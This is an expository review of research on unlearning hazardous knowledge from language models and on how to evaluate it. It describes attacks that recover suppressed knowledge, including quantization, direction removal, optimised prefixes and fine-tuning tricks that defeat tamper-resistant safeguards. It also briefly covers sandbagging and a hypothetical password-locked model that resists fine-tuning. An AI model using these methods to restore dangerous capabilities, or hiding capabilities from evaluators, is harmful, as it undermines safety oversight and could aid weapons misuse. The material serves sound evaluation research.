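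They then measured how closely the activations at layer 11 aligned with the direction associated with refusal, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Open questions that the model usually refused scored about 0.11 to 0.12. The multiple-choice versions scored about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. To test whether choosing a letter actively suppresses refusal, they disabled the ten attention heads (parallel units within attention layers) that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal's opening word rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Choosing a letter and refusing seem to compete, but 0.05 is still low, so these heads probably explain only part of the suppression. The effect was weaker in Qwen3-8B.

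Refusal training can produce a low letter score. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of safety training, to train Zephyr-7B to prefer refusals to correct answers on the topics of WMDP. The model's biology score fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, slightly below the RMU version's 29.9%. The letter format gets around a model's general tendency to refuse, but it may not get around training aimed at the answers in the test.

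*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) recommends adding free-text answers to multiple-choice tests, because multiple choice can miss damage to knowledge the model should keep and cannot fully assess methods that train a model to refuse. Models can also sometimes guess the right option without reading the question. If a model tested in both formats still picks the right letters but writes nothing useful, it has probably kept the knowledge.

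### Rounding the weights

Many people who download a model run it with its weights stored at lower precision, a conversion called quantization, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Unlearned knowledge may therefore return without anyone attacking the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, describe the basic operation on a weight $w$ as

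$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits per weight, $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in the group being rounded, and $\Delta$ is the distance between neighbouring rounded values. In their example the largest weight is 200, so $\Delta$ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 3 to 8. At 4 bits, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 3.1 and 7.8, so most of the change survives. A change smaller than $\Delta$ can also survive if it crosses the boundary between two rounded values. If the weights are spread evenly, a change of 0.5 crosses a boundary in about 2% of cases at 4 bits and 32% at 8 bits.

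Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to the weights because developers want to preserve the rest of the model. These methods use low learning rates, which keep each training step small, and penalise changes on the retain set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that models unlearned with such a penalty kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding the weights to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

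The table shows their results for the Harry Potter books, measured as overlap with the correct text, at full precision and at 4 bits. Gradient ascent trains the model to make forget-set text less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same but limits how far the model drifts from the original.

| Model | Continuing a passage | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the books | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 |
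| Never trained on the books | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 |
| Gradient ascent with retain constraint | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 |
| NPO with retain constraint | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 |

The score of 34.6 on the questions is close to a full recovery, since the original model scores 36.8 at the same precision. The never-trained control shows that about 24 of those points require no knowledge of the books. The passages give a clearer result, because the control scores under 14 and the unlearned models score 66 or more.

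But small weight changes cannot be the whole explanation. The original model had learned the books through fine-tuning at the same learning rate that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used to unlearn them, and most of that knowledge survived the rounding. Something else must make the unlearning more fragile than the learning, perhaps the total size of the changes or how they are spread across the weights.

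Recovery was also less complete for facts about famous people, which the model had learned in pretraining. After gradient ascent, rounding raised the score on questions about them from 27.6 to 49.3, compared with 76.4 in the original model. After NPO, it raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7. RMU failed the test on the Harry Potter books too, but at full precision it had also reduced the score on the retain set to zero, so rounding was partly reversing general damage to the model. None of these experiments measured hazardous knowledge, but they show why Proud and Fram's criterion requires testing at the precision people will use.

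### What probes find

Probes can be used to look for knowledge that never reaches a model's output. Lynch and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of activations, to pick the right answer to their two-option questions. On questions with implausible wrong answers, the probes worked equally well on the unlearned Harry Potter model and the original. In both models, the probes were more accurate than the original model's own answers.

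That last result could mean that the models contained more knowledge than their answers showed, or that the probes learned the task itself from their labelled examples. GPT-4 had written the trivia questions and their wrong answers, and a probe might learn what a plausible answer looks like and combine information that the model never combines. It would then find "knowledge" that the model cannot use. Lynch and colleagues also tried probes that used labels only to decide which of two outputs meant "correct". These also beat the original model's answers on the easier questions, which weakens the objection, although their accuracy varied widely between layers.

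Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, compared probes with the models' own answers on all 1,273 WMDP biology questions. They tested the original Zephyr-7B and versions unlearned with RMU, with ELM (erasure of language memory) and with SimNPO. RMU and ELM edit only a few layers, while SimNPO, a variant of NPO, changes the whole network. One probe predicted the letter of the right answer, and another judged whether a given option was correct. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

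| Model | Own answers | Answer-letter probe | Per-option probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.0 | 67 | 63 |
| RMU | 30.3 | 33 | 48 |
| ELM | 24.2 | 32 | 51 |
| SimNPO | 46.0 | 53 | 59 |

Random guessing would give the answer-letter probe a score of 25%, and probes trained on shuffled labels scored between 23% and 28%. On RMU, the probe scores above chance but only three points above the model's own answers, so it finds little information that isn't already in the output. The gap is eight points for ELM and seven for SimNPO, compared with two for the original model. This suggests that the ELM and SimNPO models contain some information about the right letter that their answers don't show.

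The per-option probe appears to find much more, but interpreting its scores depends on the chance level, which Sharma and Trivedi do not state separately. If the probe rates all four options and the highest-rated one counts as its answer, chance is 25%, and it scores about twice that on RMU and ELM. If it makes yes-or-no judgements on equal numbers of right and wrong options, chance is 50%, and it finds practically nothing in either model. If it judges every option separately, it could score 75% by always answering no, since three options in four are wrong, but its 63% on the original model makes this reading unlikely. Picking one of four seems the most natural reading, because the 63% is then close to the original model's own accuracy of 65%.

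If chance is 25%, one explanation for the gap between the probes is that an unlearned model can still partly recognise a correct option but fails to compare the options and choose a letter. The probe may also have picked up surface cues, such as correct options being longer. Shuffling the labels does not rule this out, because it also breaks the link between those cues and the right answers. Running the same probe on a model that never saw the hazardous data would be a better check.

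### Stitching in activations from the original model

In their main test, which they call activation stitching, Sharma and Trivedi run the original and the unlearned model on the same question. After a chosen layer, they replace the unlearned model's activations with the original's and let the unlearned model's remaining layers finish the computation.

With a stitch after layer 6, the RMU model's accuracy rose from about 30% to 63.2%, even though two of its three edited layers, 7 and 8, came after the stitch. A stitch after layer 8 would have been uninformative, because the two models are identical from there on. Accuracy reached 62.5% for ELM with a stitch after layer 7, and 65.4% for SimNPO with a stitch after layer 14.

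The original model may have supplied the answers behind these scores, which look like almost complete recovery. To check, Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model each question with the options in a different order from the RMU model's version, so that the right answer had a different letter. After stitching at layer 6, the RMU model chose the letter that was right in the original model's version 60.6% of the time and the letter that was right in its own version only 12.6% of the time, because the answer had come from the original model's activations. Stitching therefore shows that an unlearned model's later layers can still use the original's representations, but not that the unlearned model could have produced those representations itself.

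### Removing a direction

Removing a direction from the activations brings in far less information. For each layer, Łucki and colleagues compared the average activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous text. The difference gives a direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ (scaled to length one) that represents what the edit changed. While the unlearned model answered questions, they removed the part of each activation $\mathbf{h}$ that lay along it:

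$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

This raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. The directions come partly from the original model, but they are the same for every question, so they could not have supplied the answers to 1,273 different questions.

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes RMU as noise that obscures the model's access to the knowledge, which fits this result. If RMU had fully achieved its training goal, removing its target vector would have left no knowledge to recover. The answers came back, so the other directions must still have carried them.

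Sharma and Trivedi recovered some of the lost accuracy without using the original model. They subtracted each unlearned model's average activation on MMLU questions from its average on WMDP biology questions, then removed the resulting direction at a single layer. On 891 held-out questions, RMU's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 48.9% and ELM's from 24.1% to 39.4%, with no loss on MMLU. Random changes of the same size did not help. This is the best evidence in their study that the unlearned models had kept some of the knowledge, because the direction was computed only from the models' own activations.

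A failed probe also doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent. Li and colleagues' probes did only slightly better than chance on RMU, and so did Sharma and Trivedi's answer-letter probe. Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers with the "logit lens", which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to the activations of an earlier layer. This worked from about layer 19 in the original model, but even the best layer of the RMU model reached only 31.8%. An evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but removing a few directions restored the full score.

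### How unlearning compares with refusal training

Łucki and colleagues ran these and other tests on models unlearned with RMU and NPO, and on the model they had trained with DPO to refuse, to find out whether unlearning is really different from safety training. They consider unlearning to have failed if even one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by fine-tuning on data largely unrelated to the hazardous knowledge. The table gives biology accuracy in per cent.

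| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimised prefix in the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 hazardous passages | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set passages | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

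For the prefix test, an automated search used six WMDP questions to find a prefix that restored the answers, and it also worked on the rest of the benchmark. Li and colleagues' search had failed against RMU. Łucki and colleagues attribute such failures to the noise that RMU adds, which disrupts the standard search, so they adapted their search to RMU. The prefixes could also get the RMU model to converse again instead of producing gibberish, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident.

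The deletion test removed the weights that seemed to matter for the hazardous text but not for general questions. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score by 24 points. If those weights had stored the knowledge, deleting them should have lowered the score, so they were probably helping to block it.

NPO held up best in most of the tests, and Łucki and colleagues see signs that it removes knowledge more deeply. But it also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%, so some of NPO's resistance may come from the model being weaker in general. RMU resisted the logit lens better than refusal training did, but it was easier to reverse with every other method.

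Unlike tests that leave the weights unchanged, fine-tuning usually makes it unclear whether a model has recovered old knowledge or learned it anew, but these results avoid that ambiguity. The ten passages came from the retain set, which covers other subjects, such as general biology. They could hardly have taught the RMU model the answers to hundreds of questions about hazardous biology, so it must have kept nearly all of that knowledge through the unlearning. Fine-tuning on the ten passages lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, and fine-tuning on 1,000 such passages fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models.

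## Testing by fine-tuning, and telling recovery from new learning

A relearning test fine-tunes an unlearned model on a small amount of data to see whether the suppressed knowledge returns, and it often does. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning lowered the score of the model Yi-6B from 78.90 to zero, and fine-tuning raised it back to 78.21. But the fine-tuning may have taught the model the answers afresh, as it could have taught a model that never knew them.

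Łucki and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning on text about other subjects. That works well when the knowledge comes back, but when it does not, the evaluator cannot tell whether the knowledge is gone or the text was too unrelated to bring it back. A stronger test has to use data close to the hazardous knowledge and still rule out new learning.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

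Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. If an unlearning method has removed the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, for example, the weights should give no clue as to whether 1948 or 1949 is the right year. Formally, $I(U(\theta);Y)=0$, where $Y$ is the right answer, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about the answer.

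Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test:

1. Collect facts that nobody could infer from one another.
2. Split them at random into a training set $T$ and a validation set $V$.
3. Make the model unlearn all of them.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$ only.
5. Measure its accuracy on $V$.

The year Pac-Man was released cannot be inferred from the year Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so fine-tuning on the second fact can only make the model more willing or able to answer questions of this kind. If its accuracy on $V$ then rises well above chance, the answers must already have been in the weights.

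Deeb and Roger built four datasets, each with five parts of 157 questions. Four parts served as $T$ and the fifth as $V$.

| Dataset | Content | Where the model learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the twentieth century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, grouped into categories with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining |
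| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random years of birth | Fine-tuning |

The original WMDP was unsuitable because some questions repeat the same fact and others test a skill with the same template. Deeb and Roger filtered for these so aggressively that most of the questions they dropped were probably harmless to the test.

They unlearned each dataset from Llama 3 8B with three methods: RMU; gradient difference, which makes forget-set text less probable and retain-set text more probable; and training the model on incorrect answers. They chose settings that reduced the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the final test used multiple-choice questions, because a useful method should remove a fact however the model is asked for it.

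On the three datasets from pretraining, fine-tuning on $T$ brought accuracy on $V$ back close to its original level. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate of at least 88% for every method. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. It never gets close to zero on a four-option test, because guessing scores about 25%. If the original model scores 65%, a model that guesses has a recovery rate of 38%, and a rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of about 57%. That is four fifths of the way from guessing to the original score, so the methods still clearly failed to remove the information.

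Deeb and Roger strengthened unlearning with RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the knowledge meant to be retained fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still restored much of the forgotten knowledge. The methods therefore did not fail mainly because they had to protect other skills.

Some newer methods do far better. In 2026, Xiao and colleagues used the same test on their combination of MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU. After fine-tuning, the model's cybersecurity accuracy was only 31.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. That is 55% of the original accuracy, while guessing alone would give 43%.

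### Facts planted by fine-tuning

On the birthdays, RMU again hid the facts without removing them, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. Since the original model cannot score above 100%, accuracy on $V$ must also have been below 35%. Deeb and Roger had run the same fine-tuning on a model that had never been trained on the birthdays, and its best score was 31.2%. So these two methods seem to have removed most of what the model had learned.

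In an earlier version of the experiment, fine-tuning did recover the unlearned information. That version's dataset contained a few names that appeared twice with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the recovery largely disappeared for these two methods.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. Random birthdays may also be easy to erase individually because they have no connection to anything else the model knows. But the exact dates of historical events also seem quite isolated, and those came back. With only one planted dataset, it is hard to tell whether the invented content or the fine-tuning matters more.

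In either case, a developer should not rely on planted facts to show that a method removes hazardous knowledge, because models learn most such knowledge in pretraining. Tests on planted facts make unlearning look more effective than it is. If planted facts come back, that is still evidence against the method, and probably stronger evidence than the return of pretrained knowledge, since planted facts should have been easier to remove.

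### Whether passing the test supports a safety claim

A developer who cannot find a jailbreak has only ruled out the jailbreaks they tried. If the information is no longer in the weights, no prompt can extract it, including prompts nobody has invented yet. This is the main argument for basing a safety claim on held-out facts. The test should also catch a model that deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning on $T$ trains the model to answer, and the questions in $V$ come from the same source, so the model has little basis for treating them differently. A low score on $V$ after a serious attack would then support the premise of an inability argument, that the model lacks the information.

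Deeb and Roger point out that the test can still miss knowledge if a method hides each fact separately, for example in different layers, because reviving the facts in $T$ would then not revive those in $V$. To see how much this matters, they trained birthdays into the early half of a model's layers, reaching 98% accuracy. They then changed only the late half to suppress some people's birthdays while keeping others', which should hide the facts person by person. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on $T$ brought it back to 83%. The test can evidently find hidden birthdays, which makes the main birthday result more credible, though hiding that arises in ordinary unlearning may work differently.

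A more serious worry is that a model might resist fine-tuning altogether. Suppose a developer trains a model to recall hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password, and makes it so hard to fine-tune that training on $T$ has no effect. The model would pass the test even though its weights still hold every fact. So far, defences against fine-tuning have been too weak to make this a practical problem. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a model protected with RepNoise, a method from *Representation Noising* (2024) that pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise. With a wide enough search over training settings, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the unprotected model. As such defences improve, though, a pass will be weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

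Others worry that the test is too strict because it could report hidden knowledge where there is none. If someone could cut every fact about Harry Potter out of a model, what remained might still constrain the missing facts so tightly that the model could infer them from a little text about the books. But if what remains leads an attacker to the right answers, the model still contains the information, at least by Deeb and Roger's definition. For example, if someone replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker could recover the facts by reversing the answers. If the facts are independent of one another, a general outline of the subject should not be enough to reconstruct the missing ones.

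The test is also much easier to apply to facts than to skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where it is hard to find a set of problems that teaches nothing useful for solving another set. A developer can sometimes test the facts that a skill depends on, such as the syntax of a programming language. But practical laboratory skill may not break down into facts that can be tested this way, and a safety case about weapons would need other evidence about that skill.

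### Relearning from loosely related text

Attackers may not have any of the forget set, so evaluators also need to know what attackers could do with weaker data. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on text related to the test questions that did not answer them. In one experiment, they trained a small model to forget ten of the invented authors in TOFU, a question-answering benchmark. They then fine-tuned it on some of the forgotten questions, leaving out every question that mentioned a particular book by each author. The model often produced the missing titles. In another experiment, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books recovered the name "Hermione Granger" after fine-tuning on passages that contained neither word. Success rates exceeded 70% when the unlearning had been light, and fell as it went deeper.

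For WMDP, they collected public articles related to 15 of the questions and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They checked that none of these paragraphs directly answered a test question. They then removed the answer options from 70 questions and had another language model rate the unlearned model's replies from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67, and fine-tuning on the background text raised it to 5.2. NPO lowered the average to 1, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.08.

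These WMDP results are weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than they look, because some of the increase in ratings may come from restored fluency. Unlearning had left the model writing poor text, and the ratings depend partly on whether a reply is relevant and readable. A control model that was never trained on the hazardous material, given the same fine-tuning, would have shown how high a fluent model could score without the knowledge.

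Hu and colleagues also used a toy example to study why fine-tuning on related text can recover unlearned material. They trained Llama-2-7B to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" sometimes appeared next to each other, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on the beginning of each list, stopping at "Anthony". After 17 training steps, the model completed the pair in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in the original data. The rate was 97% for five appearances, 23% for three and zero for one. Unlearning had made each name less probable but seems to have left the association between them in place, so making "Anthony" more probable again also helped to bring back "Mark".

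The choice of text made a large difference. Fine-tuning on English text that ended in "Anthony" always brought back the pair. Lists of women's names did so in 20% of tests and gibberish in 9%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a similar topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on TOFU, fine-tuning on text about the same topic restored nothing even after many steps, while text with similar sentence structure restored the forgotten words after a few. An evaluator who chooses fine-tuning data only by topic could miss knowledge that an attacker would find.

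### Comparing with a model that never had the knowledge

Independent facts are not always available, and even when they are, a model can still learn something from $T$, such as the question format or which options tend to be right. A never-trained control measures how much of the final score comes from this kind of learning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 65% on held-out facts before unlearning, 30% after it, and 60% after fine-tuning. A never-trained control scores 33% after the same fine-tuning. The simplest measure of recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that came back:

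$$\frac{60-30}{65-30}=\frac{30}{35}\approx 86\%$$

To allow for new learning, the evaluator can use the control's 33% as the starting point instead:

$$\frac{60-33}{65-33}=\frac{27}{32}\approx 84\%$$

The two figures nearly agree because the control learned very little. The table shows the effect of a better control score with everything else unchanged.

| Control after fine-tuning | Unlearned model's lead over it | Original model's lead over it | Recovery |
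|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 27 points | 32 points | 84% |
| 45% | 15 points | 20 points | 75% |
| 55% | 5 points | 10 points | 50% |
| 60% | 0 points | 5 points | 0% |

The simpler measure would be 86% in every row. With the control at 60%, that figure would be badly misleading, because fine-tuning could account for the whole score and the test would give no sign of surviving knowledge. This result would be good for the unlearning method but bad for a safety case, because the attacker would still have reached 60% by teaching the model afresh.

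The 50% in the row with 55% is harder to interpret than it looks. Deeb and Roger ran each test twice with 157 questions, and put the margin of error on each accuracy at about 5.5 percentage points. The difference between two such accuracies has a margin of nearly 8 points if the errors are independent, so a lead of 5 points could be luck. With a single run of 40 questions, even a lead of 20 points could be luck. A ratio hides this uncertainty, especially when the control scores nearly as well as the original model.

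An evaluator who has a control model can also fine-tune it and the unlearned model on the answers themselves, then compare how fast they learn. If the unlearned model reaches 60% after 50 training steps and the control needs 400, the difference shows that the unlearned model kept something useful, even though the training data contained every answer. This comparison is closer to what a safety case needs, because it measures how many training steps the surviving knowledge saves an attacker.

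Good controls are difficult to make. If the facts were planted, the evaluator can use the model from before the planting, as Deeb and Roger did. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) describes a more exact control, a model given the same training without those facts. For knowledge from pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain a second model without the hazardous text, and few will pay for that just to run a test. Models that researchers have already trained on filtered data, such as those in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), can serve as the control instead. The control also has to match the unlearned model in general ability. Otherwise, a difference in learning speed may be unrelated to the hazardous subject.

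Matching the control's answers before fine-tuning is not enough to show removal. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a once-capable model to behave like one that had never had the capability, but it still recovered the capability faster than the other model learned it. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* found that some unlearned models seemed to match the control on the phrasings used in training, but on new phrasings they gave the forgotten facts much higher probability than a model that had never learned them.

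### Choices that decide the result

Someone who fine-tunes a model has to choose the data, the settings and when to stop, and each choice can turn a failed attack into a successful one. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by repeating the tests behind claims that two methods, RepNoise and TAR, were durable. TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), first unlearns the hazardous knowledge and then trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

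The TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP biology before any attack. Qi and colleagues repeated three of its developers' fine-tuning attacks. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and settings, but ran each attack five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time. The best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. The developers' results fell within the range of the five runs, but a single run had given a poor idea of what an attacker could do.

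This is a general problem with running an attack once. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time has a 60% chance of failing in a single run, but only about an 8% chance of failing five times in a row. RepNoise showed similar instability in its developers' own tests. At one learning rate, the defence held for three passes through the data with one random seed and failed within one pass with another.

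Comparisons between defences have the same weakness. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compared RepNoise with a newer method, BECON, under the same attack on three seeds. RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20, where lower is better, while BECON scored between 32.90 and 34.33 on all three. The first seed alone would have suggested that RepNoise was far better, although the two averages differ by less than one point.

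A fine-tuning test should include a separate search over learning rates, because a rate that is too low barely changes the model and one that is too high can damage it before any knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger tried six rates, the highest 32 times the lowest. The way the rate changes during training can matter too. Qi and colleagues found that some attacks on TAR began with a sudden jump in the loss, probably because the first few updates were large enough to damage the model. When they raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later, the jump largely disappeared and the attack succeeded much more consistently. TAR's apparent durability may therefore have depended on unstable training, which an experienced attacker would know how to fix.

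Attackers can also choose which weights to train. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added weights and needs less memory. The TAR paper reported that LoRA largely broke the defence, but only 2 of its 28 test attacks used LoRA, and its main result was an average over all 28. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 60%, the average is 27.5%, which looks safe even though an attacker would use one of the two that work. LoRA can also be a weakness when developers use it for unlearning, since Hu and colleagues found that unlearning done this way was easier to reverse.

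An evaluator should try more than one mixture of fine-tuning data. Qi and colleagues restored much of the TAR model's biology score using only its retain set, so related but harmless text can be enough, though it isn't always. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared attacks on TOFU that used forget-set data, retain-set data or both. Using both recovered the most for every unlearning method, and some models that seemed robust to the retain set alone recovered most of the forgotten content once the attacker added forget-set data.

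Finally, the evaluator needs a rule for when to stop. Longer training does not always help the attacker. In the TOFU experiments of Hu and colleagues, success fell after about 40 steps, so testing only at the end of a long run would have missed the peak. Deeb and Roger checked accuracy after each of six passes through the data and kept the best result. This is reasonable for a worst-case test, but the best result can be partly luck, as it can when an attacker tries many jailbreaks. Luck may explain part of the 31.2% that their control reached on the birthdays. The control should therefore have the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule as the unlearned model.

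### What a report of the test must state

A reader who has to judge a safety case needs enough detail to check the calculation and to see which attackers the test covers. At a minimum, the report should give:

- The source of the fine-tuning data, and how the evaluator checked that it did not contain or imply the test answers. In the original RepNoise evaluation, Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the test items also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it.
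- The accuracy of the original model, the unlearned model and the control, each before and after fine-tuning, with the number of questions and the score expected from guessing. A recovery percentage alone is not enough, since researchers calculate it in different ways.
- Every setting the evaluator tried, including learning rates, full or low-rank updates, training length and random seeds, and the rule for choosing the final result. The worst case should appear next to the average.
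- The question formats. Hu and colleagues could easily restore an RMU model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences, so either format alone would have given a one-sided picture.
- The model's general ability after unlearning and after the attack. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little hazardous knowledge only because unlearning had wrecked their behaviour in general.
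- The attack budget, in terms that can be compared with a real attacker's data, computing power and skill.

Qi and colleagues compare a good statement of the budget to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so buyers can decide whether that is enough for what they want to keep in it. The claim that an unlearned model "resists fine-tuning" doesn't allow a similar judgment, because it doesn't specify the attacker's tools or time.

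## Capability evaluations when knowledge may only be suppressed

Developers run capability evaluations to find out whether a model could help somebody do serious harm. If unlearning has only suppressed the relevant knowledge, an ordinary evaluation will underestimate what the model could do once someone recovered that knowledge. Evaluators can attack the model to try to recover it before they run the evaluation. If the attack fails, they have to decide how strong the evidence is that the knowledge is gone.

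### Lower and upper bounds

Proud and Fram's criterion depends on the highest hazardous score an attacker could reach within a budget $B$. Leaving out question formats and rounding, this is

$$C(B) = \max_{a \in A(B)} S(a(\theta))$$

No evaluator can try every attack in $A(B)$. They try a small set $T$, and whatever they find satisfies

$$\max_{a \in T} S(a(\theta)) \le C(B)$$

A test result is a lower bound on capability. One hazardous answer shows that the model can produce it, but after a thousand failed prompts the next one may still work. Evaluators cannot try every possible prompt. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

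Fine-tuning also gives only a lower bound on capability. A failed run shows that one combination of data, learning rate and training length did not bring the capability out. To claim an upper bound, a developer has to argue that no other attack within the budget would do much better. That argument is stronger if outside testers have also failed, or if the score stopped rising as the testers spent more.

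Developers have often been too optimistic about how well their defences resist fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says that research on defences often reports resistance to fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but that the best defences tested by other teams held for only several hundred steps. *TamperBench* (2026) adds that studies use different attacks, threat models and metrics, which makes it hard to judge how promising a defence is.

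Evaluators can get a more useful upper estimate of a model's capabilities by testing with more access than attackers will have. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load, and Che and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Users of a model behind an interface can only send prompts, but an evaluator can also change its weights and activations. If the evaluator cannot recover the knowledge, users probably can't either. Che and colleagues tested this inference because a short fine-tuning run could miss something that a clever prompt would find.

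### Tampering attacks as a guide to unknown prompts

Che and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods. Five were gradient difference, RMU, RepNoise, ELM and TAR. A sixth, RMU+LAT, applies RMU while an adversary perturbs the model's activations. Representation rerouting (RR) turns activations on hazardous text at right angles to their original direction, and PB&J removes from the activations those directions that matter for the forget set but not for other text. They saved eight versions of the model per method, at different stages of unlearning, and added a TAR model released by its developers, for a total of 65 models.

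Each model underwent 11 attacks. Five changed only the input: three automated searches for effective strings, one string written by another language model, and one written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted 15% of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, either on biology papers (with full fine-tuning or LoRA) or on Wikipedia text. Each attack had to work for every question, so it could not succeed by supplying the answer to a particular one.

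To compare the methods before any attack, Che and colleagues combined forgetting and retained usefulness in one score:

$$S_{\text{unlearn}} = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $M$ is the original model, $M'$ is the unlearned one, $W$ is accuracy on WMDP biology, and $U$ measures general usefulness. MT-Bench, which tests fluency by requiring long answers, makes up half of $U$. MMLU and AGIEval, two sets of exam questions, make up a quarter each. The original model scores 0, and a score of 1 means that $W$ fell to chance with no loss in $U$. RR lowered $W$ by 0.44 and $U$ by 0.01, so its score is $(0.44-0.01)/0.45 \approx 0.96$. TAR lowered $W$ by almost as much, 0.42, but also lowered $U$ by 0.38, so it scores only 0.09.

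The table shows the best version from each method, with WMDP biology accuracy in per cent.

| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.95 |
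| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.85 |

The five input attacks raised RR's accuracy by only two points, while tampering raised it by 40. An evaluator who used only the input attacks might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. RR and ELM have the highest unlearning scores, but those scores don't account for attacks, and both models recovered all or nearly all of their original accuracy. TAR's accuracy stayed at 36%, though its writing was often not fluent. That 36% applies only to these attacks, since Qi and colleagues raised a TAR model's accuracy above 60%.

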